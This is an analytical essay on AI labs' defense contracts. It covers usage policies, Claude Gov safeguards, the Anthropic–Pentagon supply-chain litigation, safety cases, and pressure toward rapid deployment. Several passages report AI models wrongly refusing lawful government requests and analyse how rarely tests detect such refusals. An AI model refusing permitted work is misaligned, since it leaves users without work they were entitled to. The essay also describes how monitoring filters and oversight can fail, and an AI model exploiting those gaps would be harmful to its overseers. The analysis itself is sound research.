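OpenAI also changed its rules early. Until January 10, 2024, its usage policy prohibited "military and warfare" uses. The rewritten policy dropped those words but still prohibited using its models to develop or use weapons. OpenAI said it wanted simpler rules and that some national security work, such as its cyber defense project with DARPA, fit its mission. In December 2024 it agreed to work with Anduril on systems to stop attack drones, and described the work as defensive. The weapons rule permitted this work, so it leaves OpenAI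 a lot of room to decide each case for itself.

When OpenAI announced its agreement for classified networks in February 2026, it said the Pentagon would not use its models for mass surveillance within the United States, to direct autonomous weapons, or to make high-stakes decisions automatically, such as scoring citizens. But the contract permits all lawful purposes, and its published clause on autonomous weapons applies where law, regulation or Pentagon policy already requires human control. OpenAI says the contract refers to those laws and policies as they stood when it signed, so the Pentagon could not remove the limit by loosening a policy later.

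OpenAI put more weight on controls it would run itself. The models stay in the cloud instead of running on a drone or another device at the front. OpenAI keeps its own filters around them, which it can update, and employees with security clearances work with the Pentagon on how it uses the models. OpenAI lost most of its written ban on military use, but if these controls work as the company describes, it kept a good part of its daily routine of monitoring a model and fixing what goes wrong.

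However, a filter can't detect every use that the three limits cover. Suppose an analyst asks the model to match a million phone locations with names. The analyst might be looking for a kidnapper under a court order or building a file on protesters, and the text of the request could be the same. In an internal memo on the day of the deal, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called the "safety layer" in OpenAI's agreement "safety theater". He was writing about a rival that had just won the business his company was losing, and he had probably not seen the controls at work. Nobody outside OpenAI and the government seems to have tested them. OpenAI says it rejected Pentagon wording that called for "minimal refusal rates", so it may have to defend these controls again as the work grows.

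### Which safeguards reached Claude Gov

Anthropic kept stricter written rules than OpenAI but was less able to check whether the military followed them. The Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Rita Lin's August 27 ruling largely for Anthropic, describes the safeguards on Claude Gov, a family of models for national security customers. The Pentagon had used these models since March 2025.

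| Safeguard | Commercial Claude | Claude Gov |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Anthropic trains the model to follow its values and refuse some requests | Anthropic trains the model, but for fewer refusals with classified material |
| Monitoring | Software detects harmful activity and can sometimes intervene | Software records risk scores that Anthropic can't see, and can't intervene |
| Usage policy | Anthropic's general rules apply | Fewer rules apply, and Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing them |

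Anthropic loosened its written rules in steps. In June 2024 it announced exceptions for selected government agencies, mainly to let them analyze foreign intelligence, and said its bans on weapons and malicious cyber operations still applied. By January 2026, its policy for the Pentagon's suppliers permitted offensive cyber operations and some kinds of intelligence collection. Throughout, Anthropic prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a system selects and attacks targets without a person's decision.

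On its commercial service, Anthropic can notice when somebody repeatedly tries to misuse Claude and close their account, but it can't see the Pentagon's prompts. The military has obvious reasons to keep classified questions from a vendor, but Anthropic therefore had to take the Pentagon's word that it was following the rules. Anthropic kept its two best-known rules when it entered defense work, but lost its usual way of learning from misuse.

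Those rules also did not cover help with targeting, the military use that has caused the most concern. According to *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, a California Law Review article, multiple accounts describe Claude as Central Command's main AI tool during the strikes on Iran. A military can comply with a ban on lethal autonomous warfare by having a person approve each target with one click, even if that person gives it little thought, so Anthropic's prohibition would not have addressed automation bias.

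The Pentagon and the cloud companies took over much of the testing. Before approving each new Claude model, they gave it prompts that imitated real tasks and compared its answers with those of people and other models. Anthropic neither ran nor supervised these evaluations. This may have been an improvement, since a customer has less reason than a vendor to test the product leniently, but it means we can infer little from the lab's own testing habits about how carefully anyone checked the military version.

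Anthropic kept its practice of staged release, at least for its most powerful model, Mythos. In April 2026 the company announced that it would offer Mythos for defensive cybersecurity work instead of releasing it to everyone. It briefed senior officials before anyone outside the company had access, and later gave access to government partners. The National Security Agency was reportedly using Mythos within weeks, while the Pentagon was still trying to remove Claude from its systems.

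Anthropic's decision to hold back a model that was very good at finding weaknesses in software looks a lot like OpenAI's cautious release of GPT-2 in 2019, when Amodei and several of Anthropic's other founders worked there. The routine may therefore be older than Anthropic. But a lab with no such history might have made the same decision.

### The two prohibitions

In fall 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon asked the company to remove all its usage restrictions and accept all lawful uses. Anthropic agreed to remove most but kept the two prohibitions. Amodei and Emil Michael, the Pentagon official in charge of the talks, exchanged emails and draft wording for three months.

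Amodei gave a different reason for each prohibition. He said that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given the harm a mistake could do. On surveillance, he argued that AI makes possible things that lawmakers never considered when they wrote existing law. Software can combine records that are each legal to collect into a detailed account of a person's life, and do this for millions of people at once. More capable models might eventually resolve his objection to autonomous weapons, but they would worsen the surveillance problem, and his argument there is partly political.

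Michael thought that Anthropic wanted a say in military operations. By his account of a December 4 meeting, Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of the prohibitions. A military would understandably refuse to do that during an attack. Lin's order describes the same remark as an offer of flexibility and finds no evidence that Anthropic sought any other role in operational decisions.

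A second dispute concerned the January 2026 raid to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Michael said that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation, and wrote that this made him doubt whether the software would keep working. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) cites media reports in the court record that Anthropic raised concerns with Palantir about its technology's role in the raid. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to Claude's use in the raid, and nobody has shown that the company tried to stop it.

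On February 24 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities". He called the company's concerns understandable but said other vendors had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would label the company a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act, an emergency law, to force it to supply Claude without restrictions. Lin later pointed out the two threats contradict each other, because one treats Claude as a danger and the other as indispensable.

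Amodei refused publicly on February 26, writing that the company "cannot in good conscience" agree. The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced the supply chain designation. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* calls Anthropic the first American company to receive that label. Michael continued to negotiate after the formal decision on March 3, writing to Amodei the next morning, "I think we are very close here."

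Anthropic told the court that dropping the limits would "erode the very purpose for which our company was founded". This is the clearest claim by any of the labs that a founding commitment governed its military work. There is some reason to believe it, because Anthropic kept the prohibitions when its customer demanded that it drop them, and says the designation cost it billions of dollars in lost business, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Google's pledge and OpenAI's ban were never tested in a comparable way.

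The prohibitions were less clearly a routine. Anthropic's founders still ran the company, so Amodei could have made a fresh decision in 2026 that happened to match his beliefs in 2021. The company also had a practical reason to keep them, since many employees had joined because of its reputation for safety and might have left. It dropped most of its other restrictions when the Pentagon asked, which suggests that its leaders were choosing which rules mattered most. A stronger test of imprinting would be whether Anthropic kept the prohibitions under a new chief executive who didn't care about them.

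Some employees of OpenAI and Google, which had accepted the Pentagon's terms, supported the prohibitions. They filed a brief for Anthropic in their personal capacities, according to the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). They had no power over their employers' contracts, but their brief suggests that a company's policy can change faster than its employees' views.

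### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth designated Anthropic under two laws, and Anthropic challenged each in a different court. The California case, before Lin, concerned a law that lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier because of the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. Lin decided that Anthropic did not fit this definition. She also found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for criticizing it, had not given the company a proper chance to respond first, and had acted arbitrarily.

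Much of her ruling concerned whether Anthropic could interfere with a model already in use. Michael had warned that the company might disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation. Anthropic showed that it could not access a model after delivery, and that the model stayed the same until somebody replaced it. The government offered no evidence to the contrary and conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other "black box" model, but argued that it could no longer trust the company.

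The 2018 Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, maliciously insert unwanted functions, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" the product so as to deny or disrupt its use. In a September 25 opinion by Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, the D.C. Circuit appeals court in Washington held that this wording does not require bad intentions. According to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), a commentary from a technology trade group that had supported Anthropic in court, the judges defined "manipulate" as skillfully arranging or controlling something, and "deny" as declining to allow it. Under these definitions, training a model to refuse a task is enough to create a risk that the law covers.

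The majority accepted that a delivered model does not change. But it reasoned that the Pentagon can't rely on AI "trapped in amber" and would need new versions, each trained by Anthropic. The military's need for frequent updates therefore gave the company repeated chances to add restrictions. The judges also noted that Claude had refused government users' requests more than once. Lin had considered one of these refusals, which occurred when the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial model. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, and she found no sign of malice or negligence.

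Katsas called the prospect of a model "shutting down unexpectedly" in an important operation "deeply sobering". The Pentagon's tests might not rule this out. If a model wrongly refuses one request in 1,000, a test with 300 prompts has about a 74% chance of detecting no wrongful refusals. Thayer (2026) had made a similar argument against Lin's decision in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a group close to the Trump administration. He wrote that she gave too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when a vendor of critical software reserves control over lawful military uses.

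But the same worry applies to every lab, because they all train their models to refuse some things. OpenAI kept the power to update its filters while the Pentagon uses its models, which is more technical control than Anthropic had. That agreement is hard to understand if the Pentagon mainly feared that a vendor could change a model's behavior. The dispute makes more sense as one about who decides which uses are acceptable. The majority came close to saying so when it rejected Anthropic's free speech claim. In a passage quoted in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), Katsas noted that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding and still won a Pentagon contract in 2025. The department acted only after the company refused the contract term.

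Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought that the words around "manipulate", such as "sabotage", limited its meaning to deliberately subversive and deceptive acts, and that Congress had not meant to punish a contractor for enforcing restrictions openly. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label. If she is right, the ruling could weaken safety habits at labs outside the case, since any company writing a strict usage policy now has to consider whether it will be labeled a security threat for it.

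The two decisions can both stand because the laws are worded differently, and the appeals court said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower one. Her ruling has not brought Claude back. A senior Pentagon official reaffirmed the exclusion shortly after it, according to Curi's *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* (2026). On October 13, Anthropic requested a rehearing, arguing that the appeals court had given the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Clearinghouse's case record, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, still listed the case as ongoing in November. Morse based his forecast of a rehearing on three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit reversed rulings that had favored the executive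 branch.

### Two meanings of "safety case"

Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute doubt that the labs' safety habits were ever suitable for military work. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), they accuse the labs of "safety revisionism", which means using the established terms of safety engineering for weaker practices. In cybersecurity, for example, red-teaming means staging a realistic attack to see whether an organization can detect it and respond, while in AI it usually means looking for prompts that produce harmful answers and then adjusting the model.

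Their criticism of the term "safety case" makes clearer what may be lost. In safety engineering, a safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. Someone must first decide how much risk is acceptable. The engineers then list what could go wrong and show that their controls keep the risk below that level.

Suppose an army wants a model to summarize patrol reports and requires that at most one in 10,000 warnings about buried bombs fail to reach the next patrol. When a report mentions a bomb, the model leaves it out of the summary one time in 100. The engineers add a separate program that searches the original report for words such as "mine" and "wire", and it catches 99 of every 100 omissions. Together, the model and the program should miss one warning in 10,000.

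The engineers must also look for ways this argument could be wrong. The model and the search program might both struggle with badly misspelled reports, so that the program catches only 90 of every 100 omissions. The army would then miss one warning in 1,000, ten times the acceptable rate. Testing the whole system would avoid assuming that the two parts fail independently, but it would take about 30,000 trials without a miss to be 95% confident of meeting the target. A good safety case explains this weakness to the official who must accept the remaining risk.

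Khlaaf and Myers West find that Google DeepMind's framework refers to a safety case as a basis for setting a target, whereas engineers use one to show that a system meets a target already set. Other lab documents propose arguing that a model will not try to undermine safety measures or cause a large catastrophe. Such an argument could be correct without showing how often the model omits a bomb from a summary.

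They care as much about who sets the acceptable risk as about the method. They draw on Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped develop modern risk analysis. Starr proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of about one death a year for every 10,000 people exposed, because people already accept that much risk in ordinary life. He thought engineers should estimate a risk and a democratic society should decide whether to accept it. They argue that AI labs have been doing both, and that familiar terms help the labs do it. An official who sees "safety case" in a vendor's document may assume the vendor has met the usual military standard.

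They don't identify an official who made this mistake, and a lab's framework doesn't exempt the Pentagon from its own rules. They give better evidence that the Pentagon itself adopted the labs' approach. Task Force Lima, which it set up in 2023 to study generative AI, evaluated general capabilities instead of starting from established safety methods. Its successor was meant for "rapid user-centric experimentation". The Pentagon's tests of Claude, which compared the model's answers with people's, also resemble the method the authors reject. They argue that AI fails in different and less predictable ways than people do, so matching the average person is not enough.

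### The best case for the labs' methods

The labs can reply that they face a different problem. A company that trains a general-purpose model doesn't know whether a customer will use it to summarize patrol reports or write award citations, so it can't list the hazards of each use. But it can test whether the model would help someone make a biological weapon, which would be dangerous in almost any setting. Red-teaming is good at this because the danger comes from people trying to get around the safeguards. A failure rate measured with ordinary users would be a poor guide to what a determined attacker could do.

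Hazard analysis also depends on people thinking of the hazard. When the labs began selling large language models, nobody had much experience of how they fail, and testers who tried things found many failures that a planning meeting would probably have missed. Some researchers have since tried to combine the traditions. In 2024 Arthur Goemans and colleagues published a template that uses a standard safety-case format to argue that a model can't give significant help with cyberattacks.

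Safety work might be divided between labs and the military as it is between engine makers and airplane makers. Regulators certify a jet engine separately from the airplane that carries it. The engine maker doesn't need to know every route the airplane will fly, but it must test the engine thoroughly and state its safe operating limits. The airplane maker then relies partly on those limits to show that the airplane is safe. By this comparison, a lab should not have to write the safety case for a targeting system, but it should give the military usable information about when its model fails.

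Anthropic's prohibition on lethal autonomous warfare was partly a limit of this kind. Amodei told the Pentagon that the company's proposals came from its knowledge of how its models behave, including their "edge cases, and failure modes". A safety engineer would normally welcome a supplier's warning that a part was not ready for a particular use, then ask for the test results. Neither Anthropic nor the Pentagon seems to have published a failure rate for Claude in that role. With one, they could have argued about how many errors were acceptable, a question the military has long experience answering.

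## What the customer, the contracts and the investors demand

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon was unusual because the company and its customer wanted different things. The Pentagon and the labs mostly agree on speed. The Pentagon has ordered its staff to get new models within weeks, judge AI systems partly by how much people use them, and remove rules that slow them down. An arms maker that had never sold to consumers would need similar habits to satisfy the Pentagon, so a lab's fast releases to the military may have little to do with its early years.

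### The order of January 9, 2026

In a strategy memo issued on January 9, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) to agree on a schedule with AI vendors so that the latest models could reach the military within 30 days of their public release (Department of War, 2026). He also made delivery within that time "a primary procurement criterion" for future models. A company that takes three months to deliver could therefore lose business to a faster rival with a less accurate model.

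Hegseth also started seven "Pace-Setting Projects". They include GenAI.mil, AI agents that help plan battles, and an effort to turn intelligence about enemy technology into weapons "in hours not years". Each project has a single leader and must show progress every month, and the military users who will take it over must give a first demonstration within six months. CDAO must measure how quickly these projects deploy software. It must also measure the usage and "mission impact" of AI systems, and the Pentagon will rely mainly on those figures to decide which systems to fund or drop.

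Mission impact is well worth measuring, but it is hard to tell whether AI improved a plan. Counting users is easy, so usage may become the main measure in practice. Managers can also raise usage by ordering staff to use AI. One official told Vincent about an "edict" to staff not to bring in any work they hadn't run through AI at least once. The aim, to make people learn a new skill, was reasonable, but staff under this rule add to the usage figures whether or not the tool helps them.

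In the memo, Hegseth also tells leaders to eliminate "blockers" in several areas, including authorizations to operate, and test and evaluation. This could mean arranging tests faster or doing fewer of them. A monthly Barrier Removal Board can waive any requirement that isn't in a statute. It can't waive operational testing of major weapons, which Congress requires by law, but it can waive Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's own policy on autonomous weapons, and most of the Pentagon's detailed test procedures. The board's decisions don't seem to be public, so outsiders can't tell whether it has waived a safety rule or only paperwork requirements.

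Hegseth told leaders to treat moving too slowly as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment". He didn't define alignment, but he probably meant what AI researchers mean by it, which is getting a model to do what people intend. He also gave no estimate of either risk, and it is hard to see how one ranking could hold for every use. The military loses little if a chatbot that fills in travel forms is unreliable or arrives six months late. Delays or errors in software that helps defend a ship against missiles could kill the crew.

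Finally, Hegseth ordered officials to add "any lawful use" language to every contract for AI services within 180 days, which would have been July 8. He wanted models without usage policies that might limit lawful military work. So the memo covers all three consumer habits, if removing a vendor's restrictions counts as frictionless design.

Hegseth credited commercial AI leadership to competition between small teams with transparent metrics, and wrote, "We must bring this model into the Department." The Pentagon is demanding these habits partly because it admires companies that have them. Customer demand is therefore a real explanation for what the labs do in defense work, but it isn't independent of the labs' own way of working.

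### Why ChatGPT took until August

Labs still moved at different speeds under the order. On GenAI.mil, Google went from an eight-week delay to same-day release, while OpenAI started work on its version in February and had it running on August 31. Before a model is released, according to Tucker, the Defense Information Systems Agency builds a secure environment for it, and the National Security Agency looks for ways that attackers could get in or the model could get out. Someone also has to find the computing power and keep track of what each user may see. A former defense official who had taken part in such tests called the process "arduous".

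It isn't clear whether OpenAI met the 30-day rule, because coverage of the announcement doesn't give the model's version. A model first released to the public in August would have met it, even though the project took almost seven months. Much of that time probably went into building the environment, which OpenAI won't have to do again, so its next few updates will be a better test.

The Pentagon's security review is an old routine that stayed in place despite an order from the department's leaders to remove whatever slows AI down. Officials may have decided that the review was worth the time. But the Pentagon, as well as the labs, is a possible example of an organization that keeps its old routines when its leaders demand new ones. On the day ChatGPT arrived, a Pentagon official still told Vincent that the department was "moving at wartime speed".

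### Advice, engineers and forecasts

Routines spread through people and information, and the labs' 2025 agreements provide for extensive exchanges of both. According to contract records The Intercept obtained, the labs could receive test data for military tasks, briefings on missions and threats, and the Pentagon's plans for adopting AI. In return, they would brief the Pentagon on how well their models perform and what they expect future models to do. They would also hold seminars and tabletop exercises, in which people talk through a simulated crisis. Google was to lead sessions on responsible AI.

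All four labs also agreed to comment on the Pentagon's strategies for adopting AI, and Google's agreement commits it to "inform" those strategies. Hegseth signed his memo six months later. Nobody has shown that a lab's advice influenced it, and the memo cites a presidential order and the administration's AI Action Plan. Still, if a supplier helps a customer decide what to demand, those demands are weak evidence that the supplier is only following orders.

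The agreements also call for "risk forecasting", in which the labs predict the dangers of their next models. The Pentagon reasons that the labs can see what is coming and help it avoid surprises. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute told The Intercept that this is a conflict of interest, and that the labs have so far offered little evidence for their forecasts and favored speculative dangers that suit them. She would rather rely on independent assessments. The labs know things about their unreleased models that nobody else can, so it makes sense to ask them, but the Pentagon should also get forecasts from people who aren't selling the models.

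OpenAI's February 27 amendment goes further by providing for company engineers to work inside the military, including at combatant commands, the headquarters that run operations in each region. OpenAI says safety and alignment researchers with security clearances will also be involved. An engineer who sits beside a planning staff can notice that people are misreading a screen and change it that week. This is a promising way to bring rapid iteration into military work, and perhaps to bring military caution into OpenAI. However, engineers were already working beside soldiers on Maven in 2020, so the practice didn't start with OpenAI.

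### Updating a model without seeing how people use it

Rapid iteration depends on learning from how people use each version, and that part of the routine may not carry over to military work. Pentagon IT officials worried early on that commercial AI companies store users' prompts and train on them, according to Breaking Defense (2026). OpenAI promised that data on GenAI.mil would stay in the government's environment and would not be used to train or improve its public or commercial models. The Decoder reported that models on classified networks could read secret documents but not learn from them.

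A rough calculation shows how much user feedback a lab could lose on a classified network. If a fault appears once in 10,000 requests and one in 100 of the people who encounter it complains, a public chatbot that handles 100 million requests a day will produce the fault 10,000 times a day and draw 100 complaints. A version on a classified network that handles 20,000 requests a day will produce it twice a day and draw one complaint every 50 days on average. If a new model replaces the old one every 30 days, there is about a 55% chance that nobody will report the fault before the model is replaced.

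Consumers will find many faults first, since the military and public models are closely related. But they won't find faults that appear only in military work, such as confusing two units with similar abbreviations. For those faults, the military could get frequent releases but little of the learning that is supposed to justify them. Engineers at the commands could make up for some of this by asking users directly, and good test data could also help.

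The Pentagon is also planning secure sites where companies could train military versions of their models on classified data, according to The Decoder. The Pentagon would keep ownership of the data, admit only company staff with clearances, and test the method on unclassified material first. This would let the labs learn from military work again, but a model trained on classified data might reveal it to someone who isn't authorized to see it.

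The labs seem to have accepted the separation of data with little resistance. This is some evidence against persistence, because a company that could not break its habit of learning from users should have fought harder to keep their data. But OpenAI already promises not to train on business customers' data by default, so it may have applied an existing commercial rule to a new customer.

### What AI firms wanted from the Pentagon

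AI companies were asking for flexible contracts well before Hegseth's memo. In *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security Through Collaborative Contracts*, Bowne (2023) surveyed decision-makers at AI firms, then interviewed some of them about the reasons for their answers. Bowne is a military lawyer who had worked with an Air Force AI program at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. He found that the firms considered the Pentagon an attractive customer despite how it buys things. They wanted negotiable contracts that came quickly and let them develop a product in stages with its users. They disliked fixed requirements and rules that don't exist in the commercial market.

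Bowne advised the Pentagon to make more use of "other transactions", agreements that avoid many of the normal purchasing rules. OpenAI's 2025 agreement is one of these, according to the contract database HigherGov. The Pentagon may therefore have offered iterative contracts in part because firms like the labs preferred them. If so, the labs' existing habits helped shape the contract before it could affect how they worked.

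Bowne did his research between 2019 and early 2023, mostly before ChatGPT existed, and studied AI firms in general. His respondents also described what they preferred, which isn't always what they did. Their preference might come from the technology rather than from habit. Developers often can't tell how well a machine-learning model will work until they try it on the customer's data, and they may have to retrain it when the data changes. Anyone who understood this would be wary of a contract that fixed every requirement in advance, whatever kind of company they came from.

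### Venture capital and the speed of war

Elke Schwarz, a political theorist at Queen Mary University of London, traces the demand for speed to investors. Schwarz (2025) argues in *From blitzkrieg to blitzscaling* that venture capital firms have changed the US military to suit their own business.

Her argument starts with how venture funds make money. Most start-ups fail or do only moderately well, and she cites an estimate that 6% of deals produce 60% of the returns. A fund might put $5 million into each of 20 companies and hope to triple its $100 million. If one company has to provide 60% of the $300 million, it must return $180 million, or 36 times what the fund invested in it. The fund's managers can't know which company that will be, so they want all of them to grow as fast as possible. Silicon Valley calls this "blitzscaling", which means putting speed ahead of efficiency while the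 outcome is still uncertain.

Start-ups usually raise money every 12 to 18 months, but the Pentagon often took 18 to 24 months to finalize a contract, so a company could run out of money while it waited. In Schwarz's account, investors responded by trying to change the Pentagon. SpaceX and Palantir sued for the right to compete for contracts. Thirteen companies and investment firms wrote to the defense secretary in 2023 to ask for reforms. Investment firms hired more than 50 former Pentagon officials, and they and their companies warned constantly of war with China.

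Schwarz finds the results in the Pentagon's language and rules. A 2022 guidebook on prototypes recommended a "fail fast, fail cheap" approach. Kathleen Hicks, then deputy defense secretary, told an audience of investors in 2024 that "moving fast and breaking things is necessary to win wars", though she made an exception for the law and the Constitution. Agreements that avoid the usual purchasing rules became more common. Schwarz worries that the military will have less oversight of what it buys and will field products before they are ready. In *Tech, Venture Capital and the Hype of War* (2026), she adds that start-ups have to exaggerate what their products can do to get the next round of funding.

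It is difficult to tell how much influence investors had, although they clearly had the money and access to press their case, and the parallels in language are striking. The war in Ukraine and China's military growth would have made many officials impatient anyway, even if investors exaggerated the threat. Schwarz accepts that defense might benefit from more agility in some of its processes. The guidebook and Hicks's speech came before the labs' 2025 agreements, so the labs were selling to a customer that already used the language of start-ups.

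Schwarz's evidence mainly concerns defense start-ups such as Anduril and Palantir, but there are some links to the labs. Founders Fund, one of the investors she discusses, has stakes in Anduril, Palantir, SpaceX and OpenAI, and an OpenAI executive was among four technology executives who became senior officers in the Army Reserve. But nobody seems to have documented an investor telling a lab to take military work. Contract revenue of at most $100 million a year would also make little difference to the value of a lab worth many billions. Association with government officials might matter more, since Schwarz argues that it makes a young company look more valuable.

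Investor pressure doesn't easily explain the labs' behavior either. Google can pay for its AI from profits, yet it has been the fastest to deliver new models to the Pentagon. Anthropic raised billions from outside investors and turned down the Pentagon's terms. Perhaps its investors thought a reputation for safety was worth more than a defense contract, but then investor pressure could explain either accepting or refusing the terms.

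### Does war reward early adoption?

A military may be impatient to adopt AI even without Silicon Valley's influence. In *Military AI as ‘Abnormal’ Technology*, Scott Sullivan (2026), who teaches law at West Point, argues that war gives armed forces their own reasons to adopt AI early. He contrasts commanders with doctors, who hesitate to rely on a new tool because they may be liable if it harms a patient. A commander who hesitates may lose to an enemy who didn't, and even a small advantage in speed can matter. Hegseth's memo adds to the pressure by threatening the budgets of exercises that don't make meaningful use of AI.

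Sullivan also argues that militaries don't bear the consequences of most of their mistakes. Taxpayers pay for failed projects, and civilians near the target suffer from bad strikes. He points out that the law of war can permit civilian harm to grow even when the software makes no errors. Commanders must weigh each strike's expected civilian harm against its military value, but they don't have to add up the harm across strikes. If software finds ten times as many lawful targets, and the military attacks them all with the same expected civilian deaths per strike, ten times as many civilians may die without any single strike breaking the rule.

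Sullivan's third reason is secrecy. A judge may notice when a chatbot invents a legal case, but outsiders rarely learn why the military chose a target. He treats secrecy mainly as an obstacle to oversight, but it can also keep a vendor from learning about its own model's faults.

Some of the contrast is overstated. The labs rushed into the consumer market after ChatGPT because they thought being late would hurt them, so haste isn't unique to war. Sullivan also treats the Pentagon's four parallel $200 million contracts as a willingness to accept losses that no business would tolerate. But $200 million was the ceiling on each contract, and many businesses pay for more than one AI model. Early adoption doesn't always bring an advantage, as the Army found with its IVAS headsets.

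His point about who suffers from mistakes is more convincing. A consumer who gets bad answers can switch to another chatbot, and the company will notice if enough people do. Someone whose house is next to a wrongly chosen target has no such influence over the company or the military.

Sullivan's example from Ukraine also supports the view that customers create these habits. A government-backed program there invites foreign arms makers to try their products in combat, and its head has praised the quick feedback and the lack of months-long waits for testing permits. These manufacturers work in short cycles because a country at war wants them to, and they don't need a history in consumer software to do so. But Ukraine is fighting for its survival, so its willingness to take risks may not be a good guide to what the Pentagon would want in peacetime.

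### Four labs under one customer

The 2025 awards come close to a natural experiment because the Pentagon gave four labs with very different origins two-year contracts with the same ceiling for similar work (Bowden, 2025, *Pentagon Awards Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI Contracts*). The match isn't perfect. HigherGov dates OpenAI's agreement to June, a month before the others' awards, and lists its potential value as just under $2 million. That may be only the money the Pentagon committed at the start, but the labs' work may still differ despite the equal ceilings.

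The four labs ended up alike in some ways, which customer demand could explain, but they still differ in ways that fit their histories, which suggests that founding matters too.

| Lab | Began as | "Any lawful use" on classified networks | Who controls the safeguards there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Search engine company | Accepted | Google must help change them if the government asks |
| OpenAI | Nonprofit research lab | Accepted, with three stated limits | OpenAI says it does |
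| Anthropic | AI safety research company | Refused | No new agreement |
| xAI | Chatbot company | Accepted | Not public |

The labs' terms were most alike on the points the Pentagon insisted on most. Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon also accepted terms similar to "any lawful use", according to Fortune (2026). These companies began with graphics chips, programming software and online bookselling, so their founding years can hardly explain why they accepted similar terms. Pressure from the Pentagon can explain it, especially since the Pentagon had already shown what might happen to a company that refused. Fortune noted that Google could point to the legal and business risks of refusing.

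The labs that accepted the clause seem to differ on who controls the safeguards. OpenAI says it keeps "full discretion" over its safety mechanisms, whereas Google agreed to adjust its own at the government's request, according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026), which relied on a report by The Information. Google's contract states that the model should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. But it gives Google no right to "control or veto" the government's lawful decisions, according to eWeek's *Google's New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over 'Irreparable Damage'*.

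The labs' origins do not easily explain why OpenAI and Anthropic kept more control than Google. OpenAI and Anthropic began as research organizations with a stated concern for safety, while Google began as a consumer company. But the part of Google that makes Gemini includes DeepMind, which was also a research lab and once wanted no military use of its work. If origins explained the difference, Google should have bargained harder than it did.

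The order in which they signed may be a better explanation. OpenAI reached its agreement on February 27, the day the Pentagon turned against the company that supplied its only model for classified work. The Pentagon badly needed a replacement, so it had reason to be generous. By the time Google signed in late April, the Pentagon already had agreements with OpenAI and xAI. OpenAI had asked the Pentagon to offer every lab the same terms, but Google either didn't get that offer or didn't insist on it. The comparison also uses OpenAI's own description of its deal but leaked wording from Google's, and Google would probably have described its contract more favorably.

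Google did show restraint in February 2026, when it withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon competition to develop voice-controlled drone swarms after an internal ethics review, according to Bloomberg's reporting in Tom's Hardware. Google had deleted its pledge not to build weapons a year earlier, but people there were apparently still reviewing projects and could still stop one. That looks more like a persistent routine than anything in Google's fast releases, because the customer presumably wanted Google to take part. It is only one decision, though, and the review may not have been the only reason for it.

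### What the missing documents leave open

The contract records can't settle much of this because many of the pages The Intercept received are heavily redacted. Later versions of the agreements list new deliverables for the labs, but the government redacted the descriptions. The text under "System Oversight" in OpenAI's February 27 amendment is entirely redacted. It might explain whether OpenAI can see how the military uses its models, which would help show how much of its monitoring routine survived.

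The documents on Google and xAI have no such section, but this doesn't show that those labs asked for less oversight, because The Intercept was still waiting for their agreements on classified networks, where the section would most likely appear. Even less is public about the May 2026 agreements. SiliconANGLE (2026) found it unclear which AI products they covered.

Even with the complete contracts, there would be only four labs to compare, and only one of them, Anthropic, refused the Pentagon's terms. Anything unique to Anthropic could then seem to explain its refusal, such as its founding purpose, its chief executive's views, or its position as the first lab on classified networks. The same problem arises in explaining the differences between OpenAI and Google.

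Customer demand is still the simplest explanation for the speed of military releases. The labs were updating their products quickly before the memo, so this demand can't have created the habit, but it gives them enough reason to work the same way for the military. A request to slow down would test whether the habit persists without that demand, but so far the Pentagon has asked the labs to speed up.

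Selection will probably matter more from now on. The memo can't explain why the Pentagon chose these labs in 2025, and there seems to be no public list of losing bidders to compare them with, although HigherGov lists OpenAI's award as openly competed. But the Pentagon has now made speed a condition for buying models and wants systems that let it easily swap one company's model for another's. Emil Michael, who oversees its AI work, told Vincent that the leading model changes every month, or perhaps every week. He also said that people using Maven liked ChatGPT better than Claude and found Grok much faster than either, though he had led the failed talks with Anthropic and was unlikely to call the change a mistake. If the Pentagon keeps choosing this way, its suppliers will be fast whether or not they have kept any of their early habits.
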